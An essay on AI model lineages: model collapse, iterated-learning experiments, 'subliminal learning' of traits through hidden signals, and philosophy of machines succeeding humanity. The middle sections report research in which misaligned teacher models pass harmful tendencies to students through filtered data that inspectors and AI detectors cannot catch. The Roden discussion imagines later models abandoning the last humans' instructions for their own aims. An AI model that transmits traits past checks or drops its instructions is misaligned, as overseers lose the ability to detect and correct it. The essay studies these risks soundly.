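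The human text doesn't have to be new. In this example, an archive with a 75 per cent share of A would work as well as new text from living writers. But the archive wouldn't contain people's descriptions of anything that happened later. Living writers also read what models write, so their own use of A might fall, which the example doesn't account for.

The speed depends on the error rates. If both kinds of change were a hundred times rarer, a models-only chain would cover less than 1 per cent of the distance in ten generations. Ten human generations take about 250 years, but developers may release ten generations of models within a decade.

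### Model collapse

Researchers first studied these chains in real models because they worried about quality. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse" in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). When models train on the output of earlier models, rare content disappears first, variety shrinks, and the output eventually becomes degenerate.

Rare content can disappear even if a model has no bias against it. Suppose one passage in 50,000 contains a certain word, and a model writes 50,000 passages, using the word at the same average rate. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains it. If the word is missing and the next model learns only from these passages, that model may never produce the word, and later models in the chain then cannot learn it. Common words are almost never lost this way.

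Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that adding the new text to the old, instead of replacing the old, can prevent collapse. The rare word then stays in the collection even when one model fails to use it. This addresses chance losses better than it addresses bias. As the example of A and B shows, a collection that keeps everything can still drift, though very slowly, as machine text comes to exceed human text.

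Developers routinely train models on text from other models, and models have kept improving. But developers rarely train on everything a model writes. Keeping only the answers that score well adds what the Price equation calls selection, which can outweigh the changes that models make as they learn. Such filtering works best where success is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

### Five predictions about language

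In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used the theory of iterated learning to predict which parts of a language would disappear and in what order. They trained two fairly small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, over ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the next trained on them. They repeated each condition five times.

These are their predictions and the results for LLaMA-2 when it trained on all the text from the previous generation:

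| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear before common ones | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, the commonest quarter 88% |
| Word forms become more regular | Regular forms of 200 English test verbs rose from 62% to 87% |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | They lasted 4.2 and 8.7 generations on average |
| Meaning and sentence structure match more closely at first, then less | The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 |
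| The distribution of word frequencies narrows | The Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that all five predictions held, and they found similar results with Mistral. But the predictions are not equally informative, because almost any theory of collapse would imply that rare constructions disappear first. They therefore also compared the pattern of losses with a published curve for how people regularise language, and found a close fit (R² = 0.94).

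The models had replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Children make the same kind of mistake, and over the centuries people tend to regularise the rarer irregular verbs, so the models seem to share a human bias. But on the same measure, about 61 per cent of the forms in human writing were regular after far more than ten generations of speakers, and the models went well above that. Whatever keeps irregular verbs in use among people was missing or weaker in the chain.

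The fifth result is harder to interpret. The Zipf exponent measures how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest. A lower exponent on its own means that common words dominate less, though Guo and colleagues treat it as a sign that rare words are vanishing. The direct measurements of rare constructions are better evidence of lost variety.

### Why the fourth prediction matters most

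Guo and colleagues treat the rise and fall in the fourth row as the critical test. In a systematic language, sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. "Ann sold a boat to Raj" and "The farmer sold a cow to his neighbour" both describe a sale and name the seller, the goods and the buyer in the same order. The score measures how well similarities in meaning match similarities in structure.

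The prediction comes from experiments by Simon Kirby and colleagues on human communication. When people only have to learn a language and pass it on, they simplify it, in extreme cases until one word stands for many things. If they also have to communicate with it, they keep the distinctions they need, and the language becomes systematic. Simplification might therefore help a language at first by removing clutter, then damage it by removing distinctions people need.

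The first few generations may merely have cleaned up messy text. To test this, the researchers started some chains from artificial text with completely regular grammar. The score still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. A rise of 0.02 is weak evidence from the study's most important control. The final scores are more persuasive, because chains that began at 0.41 and 0.52 ended close together, at 0.31 and 0.33. According to Guo and colleagues, human chains in Kalish's experiment also converged, settling on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship they had started with.

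The researchers then tried passing on only some of the text. Keeping a random 70 per cent made no significant difference to the final score. In another condition, a larger model graded each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent and whether it survived being summarised. When each new generation trained only on the best 70 per cent, the score after ten generations was 0.48, higher than at the start. This selection also slowed the growth of regular verbs, but their share still rose from 62 to 71 per cent.

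A chain of models can therefore keep some features of human language if something selects text that communicates well. It is less clear whether this selection could work without people. The grader was trained on human text, and people designed its tests. It also only graded passages and never had to act on them, as a listener does. If machines had to understand one another to complete a task, the task itself would favor keeping useful distinctions, but these might not be the ones people care about. For example, two machines coordinating a delivery need to agree on the address, which they can do without irony.

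### People had not left the chain

In each generation of their experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the latest machine-written passages. The base model had already learned from a huge amount of human text. They started from the same model each time to match the theorem's assumption that every learner has the same prior, and to separate the effects of the text from changes that build up in a model over repeated training.

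So every learner in the chain had learned English from people before it read anything by another model. In this experiment, the model's inductive bias therefore includes a great deal of human culture. If the chain converges on that bias, it is partly converging on a simplified version of what people wrote.

If machines continued the line without people but kept building new models on an old base model, its human inheritance would limit how far each generation could drift, somewhat as genes may restrain human culture. If every generation instead started from random weights and learned everything from the previous generation's text, no human text would limit its drift. Guo and colleagues' results might then underestimate the losses. They could also overestimate them, because the largest current models write far better than the ones in the experiment and might not lose the same constructions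 at the same rate.

### An owl in the numbers

In the cases so far, models have passed on traits that a careful reader could find in their text. A model that writes "wringed" gives the next model an example to copy. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*) that models can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

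Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and simple punctuation, and kept 10,000 of the rest. Then they trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, which had not been told it loved owls, on these numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

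The same effect appeared to varying degrees with all five animals and all five trees in the main experiment. Training on numbers from a model with no special instruction had no comparable effect, so training on numbers alone wasn't responsible. Numbers from a model that favoured a different animal didn't make the trained model favour owls either. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so their order mattered.

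In a more worrying experiment, Cloud and colleagues started with a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure computer code, a kind of training known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They had it produce numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of harmless teachers. When the harmful teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and appeared harmless, the student gave harmful answers about 8 per cent of the time.

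The filters are unlikely to have missed a subtle reference to owls. People who inspected the data found nothing, and a language model used to detect the hidden trait did no better than chance. When the researchers put the numbers into a model's prompt instead of training it on them, its choice of animal didn't shift reliably, even when the prompt included the whole collection. The trait passed only when training on the numbers changed the model's weights, the adjustable values inside its network.

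### How closely related must the models be?

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) announced the finding and wrote that it occurs only if teacher and student share a base model. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) uses "mainly" instead of "only". In the *Nature* paper, the base models can be the same or "behaviourally matched", meaning that one has learned to respond like the other.

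The evidence suggests that preferences pass between language models almost only when the models began from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues tested every pairing of four OpenAI models, and also paired GPT-4.1 nano with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Preferences passed reliably between only one pair of different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and they passed in both directions. An OpenAI developer has said in an interview that these two models began from the same weights.

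The evidence about matching comes from a much simpler network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers gave this network, the teacher, extra outputs with no meaning, then trained a student network to imitate only those outputs on random images. The student learned to recognise digits without having seen one in training, provided it had started with the same weights as the teacher. A student with different starting weights learned to do this only if the researchers first trained it to imitate the teacher's original responses, and even then the effect was weaker. Language models could plausibly become similar enough in the same way, since companies often train one model to imitate another, but an experiment on a digit network can't establish that they do.

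### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting point is so important. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step that improves it at some task, such as naming owls. The student then takes one step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any other task. If ΔT and ΔS are the changes in their weights, then for a small enough step:

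ΔS · ΔT ≥ 0

The product on the left measures how far the two changes point in the same direction. It can't be negative, so imitation never moves the student directly away from the teacher. Unless the product is exactly zero, which is very unusual, the student also gets slightly better at the teacher's task, even though it has seen no examples of that task.

A made-up network with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its tendency to choose owls equals a, and the number it writes equals 2a + b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to choose owls raises its a to 0.1, so it now writes 0.2. The student still writes 0, and is then trained towards 0.2. Because a affects the output twice as much as b, this training raises a twice as much, for example to 0.04, while b rises to 0.02. The student now writes 0.1 and is slightly more likely to choose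 owls, even though it was trained only on the teacher's number.

A student that instead started with a at 0.1 and b at 0.3 writes 0.5, so it has to lower both weights to imitate the teacher, which makes it less likely to choose owls. The teacher's number carried information about owls only for a network that had the same starting weights as the teacher.

The theorem covers a single small step in which the student imitates the teacher's full set of probabilities, but the students in the experiments took many steps and were trained only on filtered samples of the teacher's output. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge this and say the exact conditions for the effect remain unknown. The theorem also gives only the direction of the change, so it can't explain why the preference for owls rose by nearly 50 percentage points while some other traits hardly moved in other models.

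### A fragile effect

Later work suggests that the effect may depend heavily on how developers train the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models whose weights are public. LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called "rank". In Qwen, a preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both passed more weakly at higher and lower ranks, and neither passed when the researchers trained all the model's weights. A preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank.

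The effect also depended on the instructions that came before a question. Before training, Qwen named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them 50.4 per cent of the time when the prompt began with the same line as in training, which identified the model as Qwen. Without that line, it named them 12.9 per cent of the time. Nief and colleagues could remove most of the effect by switching off the additional weights only at the word "Qwen". Similarly, Cloud and colleagues had found that their open models showed more consistent preferences when a few numbers came before the question about animals.

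The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is probably too strong. The digit network learned its hidden lesson through ordinary training, so LoRA can't be necessary in every kind of network. They also couldn't examine the method OpenAI uses to train models for outside customers, which produced the strongest results in *Nature*. Their findings show that a shared base model isn't enough to pass on a trait. A developer who trained all the weights, or users who asked questions in a different setting, might never see the trait.

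*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* provides further evidence that the signal lies in details of the weights and not in the meaning of the data. Adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student increased the transfer 2.7 times in Google's Gemma and 1.8 times in Meta's Llama. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, another sign that the set-up matters a lot. The students also resembled their teachers in what produced a trait. When the researchers produced it by adding a fixed pattern to the teacher's internal activity, the student learned to imitate that pattern, but it didn't do so when they used a written instruction instead.

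### A second inheritance?

A model's weights can be compared to a person's genes, and its training text to a person's culture. The comparison fits best when developers start a new model from an old one's weights, which is ordinary practice. This passes on everything the old model had learned, including things that nobody could put into words, and it doesn't depend on LoRA or an opening line. The owl experiments show that shared weights also affect what a model can learn from another model's text, as shared biology affects what people can learn from one another.

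The student's preference for owls counts as culture under the definition used for people. But culture can normally spread to anyone who understands it, while this preference is like a gene in that it passes only between close relatives. A person or a model from another family could study the numbers at length without becoming fonder of owls.

The teacher and the student are both copies of one base model, so they are more like siblings than like parent and child. But human siblings can't give each other genes. Bacteria are a better comparison, because they can pass genes to their neighbours, and often do so more easily when the neighbours are closely related.

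This channel is not human in how it works, since people can't copy the connections in one brain into another. But what it carries is largely human, because most of what a base model's weights contain came from human text. Even the preference for owls came from people. Cloud and colleagues wrote the instruction to love owls, and the model could follow it only because people had written about owls. Human genes are different in this respect, because they existed long before there was any culture for them to carry.

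The channel could still carry traits away from their human sources. If a model accidentally acquires a harmful tendency during training, as the model trained on insecure code did, related models that train on its output may acquire it too. Nobody who checked that output would find anything to remove. In the example of A and B, by contrast, someone could at least count how often each form occurred. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety tests also consider where a model and its training data came from.

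It is unclear how many generations such a trait would last. Cloud and colleagues mainly studied one step, from a teacher to a student. If each student acquired half of its teacher's extra preference for owls, only about 3 per cent would be left after five steps. Developers could probably weaken the transfer further by using a teacher from another family of models. Adding human text should also dilute the trait, since people don't write from a model's weights. A chain of models without people would lose that dilution, and if all the models came from one base model, it would also lose the protection of using different families.

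## A last human generation that leaves only its models

Suppose everybody on Earth becomes infertile at once. Nobody dies early, and the last people grow old in reasonable comfort. About a century later the last person dies, leaving machines that can run power stations and chip factories, and models trained on everything people have written, recorded or filmed. Whether the machines then continue humanity depends on what they do and on what humanity is.

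The scenario involves no violence, because killing everyone would be wrong whatever came afterwards. It has five versions:

- The library. Books, films and files of trained models lie in a dry vault, but nobody reads the books or runs the models.
- The fixed models. Models answer one another's letters, perform plays and discuss old novels, while robots replace worn-out parts. The models never change, and they keep no record of what they write.
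- The developing line. Models criticise old works, write new ones and train successors that do the same. They include the human archive in every successor's training text, which slows the losses that occur when models learn only from one another. These machines have feelings.
- The unfeeling line. The machines behave exactly like those in the developing line but feel nothing.
- The untaught children. Long after the last death, machines find frozen human embryos and bring them to birth in artificial wombs. They feed and protect the infants, but teach them no language, stories, skills or customs.

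A book, like a pot, isn't itself culture, so the library contains no culture, only things from which somebody could acquire it. The fixed models hold culture they learned from people, but nobody learns it from them. In the developing and unfeeling lines, machines pass it on. The children receive none of it.

Untaught children who grew up together might soon develop a culture of their own. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no common language, created a sign language after schools brought them together from the late 1970s. They had an easier start than the untaught children would, since they had grown up in families with customs and gestures. The untaught children might still invent a language, but it would not descend from any earlier human language.

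### Humanity as a lineage

In *A Matter of Individuality*, the philosopher David Hull (1978) argued that species must be historical entities, each with its own place and period, to play their part in evolution. Biologists had traditionally thought of species as classes of things with the right features, in the way that chemists count any atom with 79 protons as gold, wherever it came from. On Hull's view, a horse belongs to its species because of its ancestry, much as a cell belongs to a body because of where it grew. Beings identical to us would therefore not be *Homo sapiens* if they had a separate origin.

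Hull's thesis is about species in general, so it applies here only if humanity is the species Homo sapiens. If so, humanity ends with the last person in all four machine cases, however much the machines know. The untaught children continue humanity even before they speak, and because the frozen embryos already belonged to the lineage, humanity never quite ended. On this genealogical view, cultural transmission is neither necessary nor sufficient for humanity to continue.

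An unbroken chain of causes isn't enough to make two things parts of the same species. Hull's reasoning therefore doesn't make language models part of ours, even though they have a particular history and such a chain connects them to us. Modern humans probably descend from Homo erectus, yet Homo erectus is extinct. John Dupré, in *What Species Are Individuals?*, adds that a lineage is a process, and that a process counts as an individual only if something holds it together. He thinks sexual reproduction is the most plausible candidate. It mixes the genes of a population in every generation, and no model can contribute to that mixing.

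One problem with the reply is that most species don't reproduce sexually. Dupré suggests that in those species a new lineage might start with each individual, or with each significant genetic change. In *The individuality of species*, the philosopher Marcel Quarfood (1999) reviewed the arguments and concluded that we can think of species as individuals but don't have to, so the genealogical view is optional in biology.

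A more serious worry is that lineage may be the wrong thing to care about. In *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means in debates about extinction, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everybody's ability to reason. People would still be Homo sapiens, but they could no longer use complex language, make art or do science. She thinks many of us would say humanity had not survived.

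The best defence of the genealogical view is that a thing can survive in a terrible state. If a stroke leaves a woman unable to speak, her family may grieve for what she has lost, but they don't conclude that she has died. Someone who accepts the view can likewise regard the virus as a catastrophe without concluding that humanity has ended. The untaught children are better off than the virus's victims, since they could still learn a language if anyone taught them one. The defence works, but it requires giving up the idea that humanity's survival guarantees the survival of what we value in it.

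### Descent through technology

Hull's concept of a lineage excludes machines, so asking whether they could descend from us requires a different one. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, David Roden (2013) distinguishes two senses of "human". Members of Homo sapiens are narrowly human. The Wide Human is the network of people and the things they depend on, including languages, cities, legal codes and computers. Anything that depends on this network to keep functioning, and contributes to it, is widely human. Roden's examples include domesticated animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes.

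Roden draws the boundary this widely because he thinks that if culture and technology helped to make us human, our descendants could come from any part of that mixture. Even the ability to multiply very large numbers depends partly on things outside the skull, since people have to learn a written system and a routine for using it. Human brains may also have become good at learning language because earlier people had already begun to use symbols.

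Narrow descent, as he explains in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an earlier summary of the argument, runs through sexual reproduction. Wide descent has a definition in two parts. Something is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process, and if the cause of that process is either:

1. a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or both, or
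2. another wide human descendant.

People belong to the Wide Human, so the first model they train is a wide descendant under the first part of the definition. If that model trains another after everyone has died, the second model qualifies under the second part, and so does every later model in the line. The definition doesn't mention culture, so a machine that people built without teaching it anything would also be a wide descendant, as would every book in the library. Cultural transmission is therefore not necessary for wide descent. It isn't sufficient either, since a wild parrot could learn a greeting from hikers without becoming a wide descendant. A model trained on human text qualifies only because training is a technical process.

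Descent doesn't make the machines human, because Roden says a wide descendant need not be human in either sense. It stops being widely human if it goes "feral" and can function and reproduce outside the human network. It and its own wide descendants are then posthuman. When Roden wrote, no artificial intelligence met this condition, because they all needed people to build and maintain them and other human artefacts to power them.

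Roden tightened the condition in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018). He requires posthumans to be agents, which rules out the library. Otherwise every ruin and discarded phone would become posthuman when people stopped using it. He also requires that posthumans be able to acquire purposes people didn't give them, which seems to exclude the fixed models, even though robots may keep them running for centuries. The developing line can qualify, and so can the unfeeling line, because the condition requires independence but not experience. The untaught children are narrowly human, and the artificial wombs make them wide descendants as well.

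This account leaves unclear whether the machines in this scenario would be widely human. They depend on a network of mines, power stations and factories that people began. If that network is still the Wide Human after its people are gone, then every machine that depends on it and contributes to it is widely human, and humanity continues without any people. If the network stopped being human when its last person died, the machines became posthuman without changing. Roden calls people "obligatory" parts of today's technical systems, which suggests the second answer, but he limits that claim to the present.

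His 2018 paper offers a partial solution. At first the machines might do only what the last people asked, such as keeping the archive dry and the power on. Later models might drop those instructions and adopt their own aims. The break would come with that change, perhaps long after the last human died. Roden also accepts that disconnection can happen by degrees, and he concludes in the same paper that his theory has no criteria for deciding when it has happened. So he can't say exactly when humanity ends, but his account explains why there might be no exact answer.

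The breadth of "wide descent" causes Roden less trouble than the breadth of "descendant" caused Hanson, who used the word to argue that we should favour AIs. Roden draws no such conclusion. He deliberately speaks of technical "alteration" instead of "enhancement" because posthumans might be better than us, worse, or impossible to compare with us.

### Others who care about the same things

Billions of people will die over the next century whatever happens. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen asks why it would be so much worse if nobody survived them. One common answer is that the future could contain enormously many good lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave another in his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, in which "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death.

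Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He then turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile, as in our scenario. The infertility doesn't make anyone die early, so fear of a violent end can't explain why the prospect is so bleak. Scheffler thinks many activities would come to seem pointless, because we rely more than we notice on strangers living on after us. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that might take fifty years would have an obvious reason to stop. He suggests that people might also lose heart in scholarship, music and even some everyday pleasures.

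In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. A tradition lasts only if later people value it too. Choir members who love an old setting of the Mass want the score kept safe, but they also want other people to sing it, argue about its tempo, and perhaps write something in reply.

This makes cultural transmission necessary for most of the particular things we care about. The untaught children might come to love one another and discover prime numbers, but they couldn't take up the Mass. They wouldn't need to share our genes to take up our culture, just as people in Vanuatu adopted languages from people to whom they were barely related. But transmission isn't sufficient, because someone can learn everything about a tradition and not care about it, much as a man may inherit his aunt's recipes and keep them in a drawer.

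Scheffler wrote about people, so applying his ideas to machines is an inference. His essay "Valuing" treats valuing as partly emotional. To value something is to believe it is worthwhile, to see it as giving one reasons to act, and to be open to feelings such as pride in its success or grief at its loss. On that account, nobody values anything in the library. The fixed models might have feelings about the Mass if they are the sort of thing that can feel, but they can't develop the tradition. The developing line can do both. The unfeeling line could tune its organs every week and perform the Mass perfectly, but it wouldn't value either, because no machine in it would feel anything if they were lost.

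Even machines that felt as deeply as we do could take up only part of what we value, and this is a bigger problem for the view than whether machines can feel. Much of the work people do is for other people. Medicine, schools and playgrounds have no purpose without people who fall ill and children who need to learn and play. The cancer researcher wants to help patients, so it would be little comfort to her if machines finished her work after the last patient had died.

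A defender could answer that practices have always ended when people no longer needed them, and that few people miss vaccinating whole populations against smallpox. But that vaccination stopped because it had succeeded, and the people it protected went on living. Medicine would not have succeeded if it stopped because there were no more patients. The defence is stronger for mathematics, music and astronomy, which machines might pursue for the same reasons we do. On Scheffler's view, then, the developing line could relieve some of the last generation's despair, and how much would depend on what each person had cared about.

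### Humanity for its own sake

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick bases his case against human extinction on humanity's own value instead of on the projects of the living. He argues that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for its usefulness to somebody. He wants to explain why extinction would be bad without saying that we ought to create as many happy people as possible. If only the number of happy people mattered, it would be just as good for trillions to live at the same time and then die out as for the same number to live over a million years. Frick answers that we can respond to something's value by protecting or cherishing it, without wanting more of it.

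Finneron-Burns asks what exactly has this value. If it is individual human beings, then respecting their value doesn't require us to create more of them, and humanity could die out without any disrespect to it. Frick told her that he did not intend this reading. If it is humanity as a whole, he needs to explain how protecting the whole can require new members. The Great Sphinx can last without new Sphinxes, but humanity needs new people to survive because its members die.

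She offers a better comparison herself. Someone who values a forest doesn't have to plant more forests, but does have to let new trees replace those that die. Humanity could have final value in the same way, as a whole that lasts while its members change. This rescues Frick's argument, but it leaves open how many members humanity needs and whether they all have to be of the same kind.

The answer for the developing line depends on the second matter. Frick says that humanity is special because of its capacities for complex language, rational thought, response to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. If the capacities have final value, the developing line could preserve it. If the value belongs to humanity, and the capacities are only the reason humanity has it, then machines with the same capacities would be a different valuable thing, and humanity would still be lost. A museum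 that owned a Vermeer would not burn it in exchange for a better painting. The second reading fits Mogensen's grouping of Frick with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better.

Frick discusses a case much like the untaught children, and his treatment of it suggests that he values more than the species. He imagines that each human generation starts from nothing, without knowing that earlier ones existed. The species survives, he writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Cultural transmission is therefore necessary for much of what he values. On the second reading, there also have to be people. On the first, transmission to machines would be enough if they could reason, respond to moral reasons and appreciate art. The library has none of these capacities.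 The fixed models may have some, but they have no continuing history. The unfeeling line can produce art, but it is doubtful whether it can appreciate any.

Other philosophers have chosen the capacities. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and sees no reason to think the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. Toby Ord says that if we ever give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his sense includes them. Derek Shiller's *In Defence of Artificial Replacement* (2017) goes further. It argues that if artificial beings would have much better lives than we do, we should bring about our own extinction so that they can have the resources.

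Finneron-Burns rejects this. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so machines would not continue it even if they could do everything we do. To justify including bodies, she appeals to Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots write the symphonies may not matter from the universe's point of view, but it matters to us because we feel a kinship with our own kind.

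Her definition also changes when humanity ends. She considers a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can survive and reproduce but never rebuild the population, and concludes that humanity has already ended. By the same reasoning, humanity would end once the members of the infertile generation were too few and too frail to carry on a culture, but most people would find it odd to say that those still alive had outlived humanity.

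Bostrom could object that kinship is a poor basis for judging value, since people have used it to excuse much cruelty towards outsiders. But a person who rescues her own family's letters from a fire needn't believe they are better than her neighbour's. Partiality becomes prejudice when it leads us to mistreat others, and wanting humans to go on existing needn't involve mistreating machines. This reply shows that it is reasonable to want human beings to continue. It does less to show that "humanity" must refer only to them, though adopting Bostrom's definition would not make people who long for grandchildren want them any less.

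### Machines that feel nothing

Neither Hull nor Roden gives feelings any role in descent, but on Scheffler's view they make a great difference, so it matters whether the developing line is possible at all. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, most participants favoured the view that artificial systems could have subjective experience, at least in principle. Some argued that the brain matters because of what it does, and that something made of other materials could do the same. Others imagined gradually replacing a conscious creature's parts with artificial ones, which makes it hard to say at what point experience would stop. These are reasons to think that machines with feelings are possible, but they don't show that a line of language models would have them.

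*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a machine without a metabolism can't be conscious. A machine that seemed conscious would be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious being but experiences nothing. If that is right, the developing line can't exist, and every machine that appeared to belong to it would belong to the unfeeling line. The argument rests on idealism, the view that consciousness is more basic than matter, so readers who don't accept idealism have less reason to accept the conclusion.

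The last generation would find it hard to tell the two lines apart. A person's detailed description of grief is ordinarily good evidence that they have felt it. A model has learned from millions of descriptions by people who grieved, so it could produce an equally good one whether or not it felt anything. Instructing it to deny having feelings would not help, because the denial would then come from the instruction.

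A zombie world might still contain something of value. A proof is correct whether or not anyone enjoys it, and some people think a beautiful landscape is worth preserving even if nobody will ever see it. But comfort, friendship and delight seem to need someone who feels them. Whether our descendants are conscious could therefore matter more than whether they are human or artificial, though it gets less attention in at least one sample. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found seven chains, from six speakers, in which AI makes people obsolete and succeeds them as a species. Three chains, from two speakers, concluded that extinction would destroy all value by ending consciousness. These numbers are too small to show what people in general think.

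### Three questions

The four views look like rival answers to a single question, but side by side they turn out to address different things:

| Case | Does the biological lineage continue? | Are there wide descendants? | Does anyone care for what we valued? | Does what Frick values survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library | No | Yes, but only as objects | No | No |
| The fixed models | No | Yes, but probably not posthuman | Perhaps, without adding to it | Very little |
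| The developing line | No | Yes, and eventually posthuman | Yes, in part | Only if the capacities are what has value |
| The unfeeling line | No | Yes, and eventually posthuman | No | At most in part |
| The untaught children | Yes | Yes, and they are human | Only what they find for themselves | In part |

Hull and Roden help answer whether humanity continues, while Scheffler and Frick are more concerned with whether something valuable continues. Either could continue without the other. The untaught children would continue the species, perhaps in misery, and the developing line might fill the world with music and friendship after humanity had ended.

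Neither answer settles whether the change would be acceptable to the people whom the machines replaced. Suppose the developing line could arise in three ways: a disease makes everybody infertile, everybody freely decides to have no children, or a government sterilises everybody. The machines afterwards could be identical in all three cases, so humanity would have ended to the same extent and the same valuable things would exist. But the people sterilised by force would have a grievance that nothing the machines later made could redress.

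Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the philosophical positions on extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what the world loses afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if we died out. Someone with an equivalence view would object strongly to forced sterilisation but might not object at all if people freely chose to stop having children. Someone with a further-loss view could object to both, although a flourishing line of machines might reduce the loss. Shiller's argument would favour replacement if the machines' lives were good enough.

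### Would people accept it?

Living people have their own reasons to want their line to continue. Toby Handfield, in a paper for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, argues that the most important reasons for prolonging our species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons, which don't depend on anybody's attachments, but that these will probably come to favour ending the species. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. An argument like Shiller's can supply at most the impartial kind, so it doesn't weaken the reason a couple have for having a child they want.

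A few people welcome replacement by AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium about a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, which Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. When the former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella joked that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Attendance was by invitation only, so the audience's views are no guide to what other people think.

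Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the usual name for this movement hides a larger group. Vox defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as our rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if we went extinct. Torres argues that many others in Silicon Valley reject that view but hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist because both expect our biological species to be replaced. People who hope to upload their minds would see an important difference, since they expect to be among the successors. Finneron-Burns would agree with Torres about whether humanity survives, but not necessarily about whether the uploaded people have lost anything.

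Opinion could also change for reasons unrelated to the merits of replacement. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit notes that the risks of AI are painful to think about. Ideas that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieve the pain, so he expects cultural evolution to produce and spread them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that an ideology might persuade humanity to give up setting its own goals, and cites an attempt in 2015 to found a religion, Way of the Future, that would worship a godhead based on AI. If Kulveit is right, widespread acceptance of such ideas would be weak evidence that people had examined the case for replacement and found it good, though the ideas could still be true.

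At present there is little sign of widespread acceptance. In September 2026 the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online about AI for *Politico*. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue it. The respondents were judging a danger and weren't asked to suppose that the machines would look after human culture. Someone who would welcome such heirs could still fear being killed by them.

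In a second, more relevant poll, Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that people in Silicon Valley present as utopias. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that Americans do not see these futures as desirable. But people can dislike these utopias without rejecting every possible successor, and they may know too little about any successor to judge.

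Roden thinks this ignorance is hard to avoid because we can't predict what posthumans would be like, so we can evaluate their lives properly only once some exist. He concludes that anyone who wants to evaluate them has an interest in creating them or becoming one. Some posthumans might be disastrous for us, but Roden replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including the decision to give a technology up. His reply defeats only the most extreme form of caution, because people could still insist on small, reversible trials while there are plenty of humans to judge the results.

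An infertile generation would have less time for trials. It would also be choosing between leaving machines and leaving nothing, whereas people who reject replacement today can compare it with a future that contains children. Members of the last generation might be glad to leave machines and still wish they had children, like a childless couple who leave their house to a museum.
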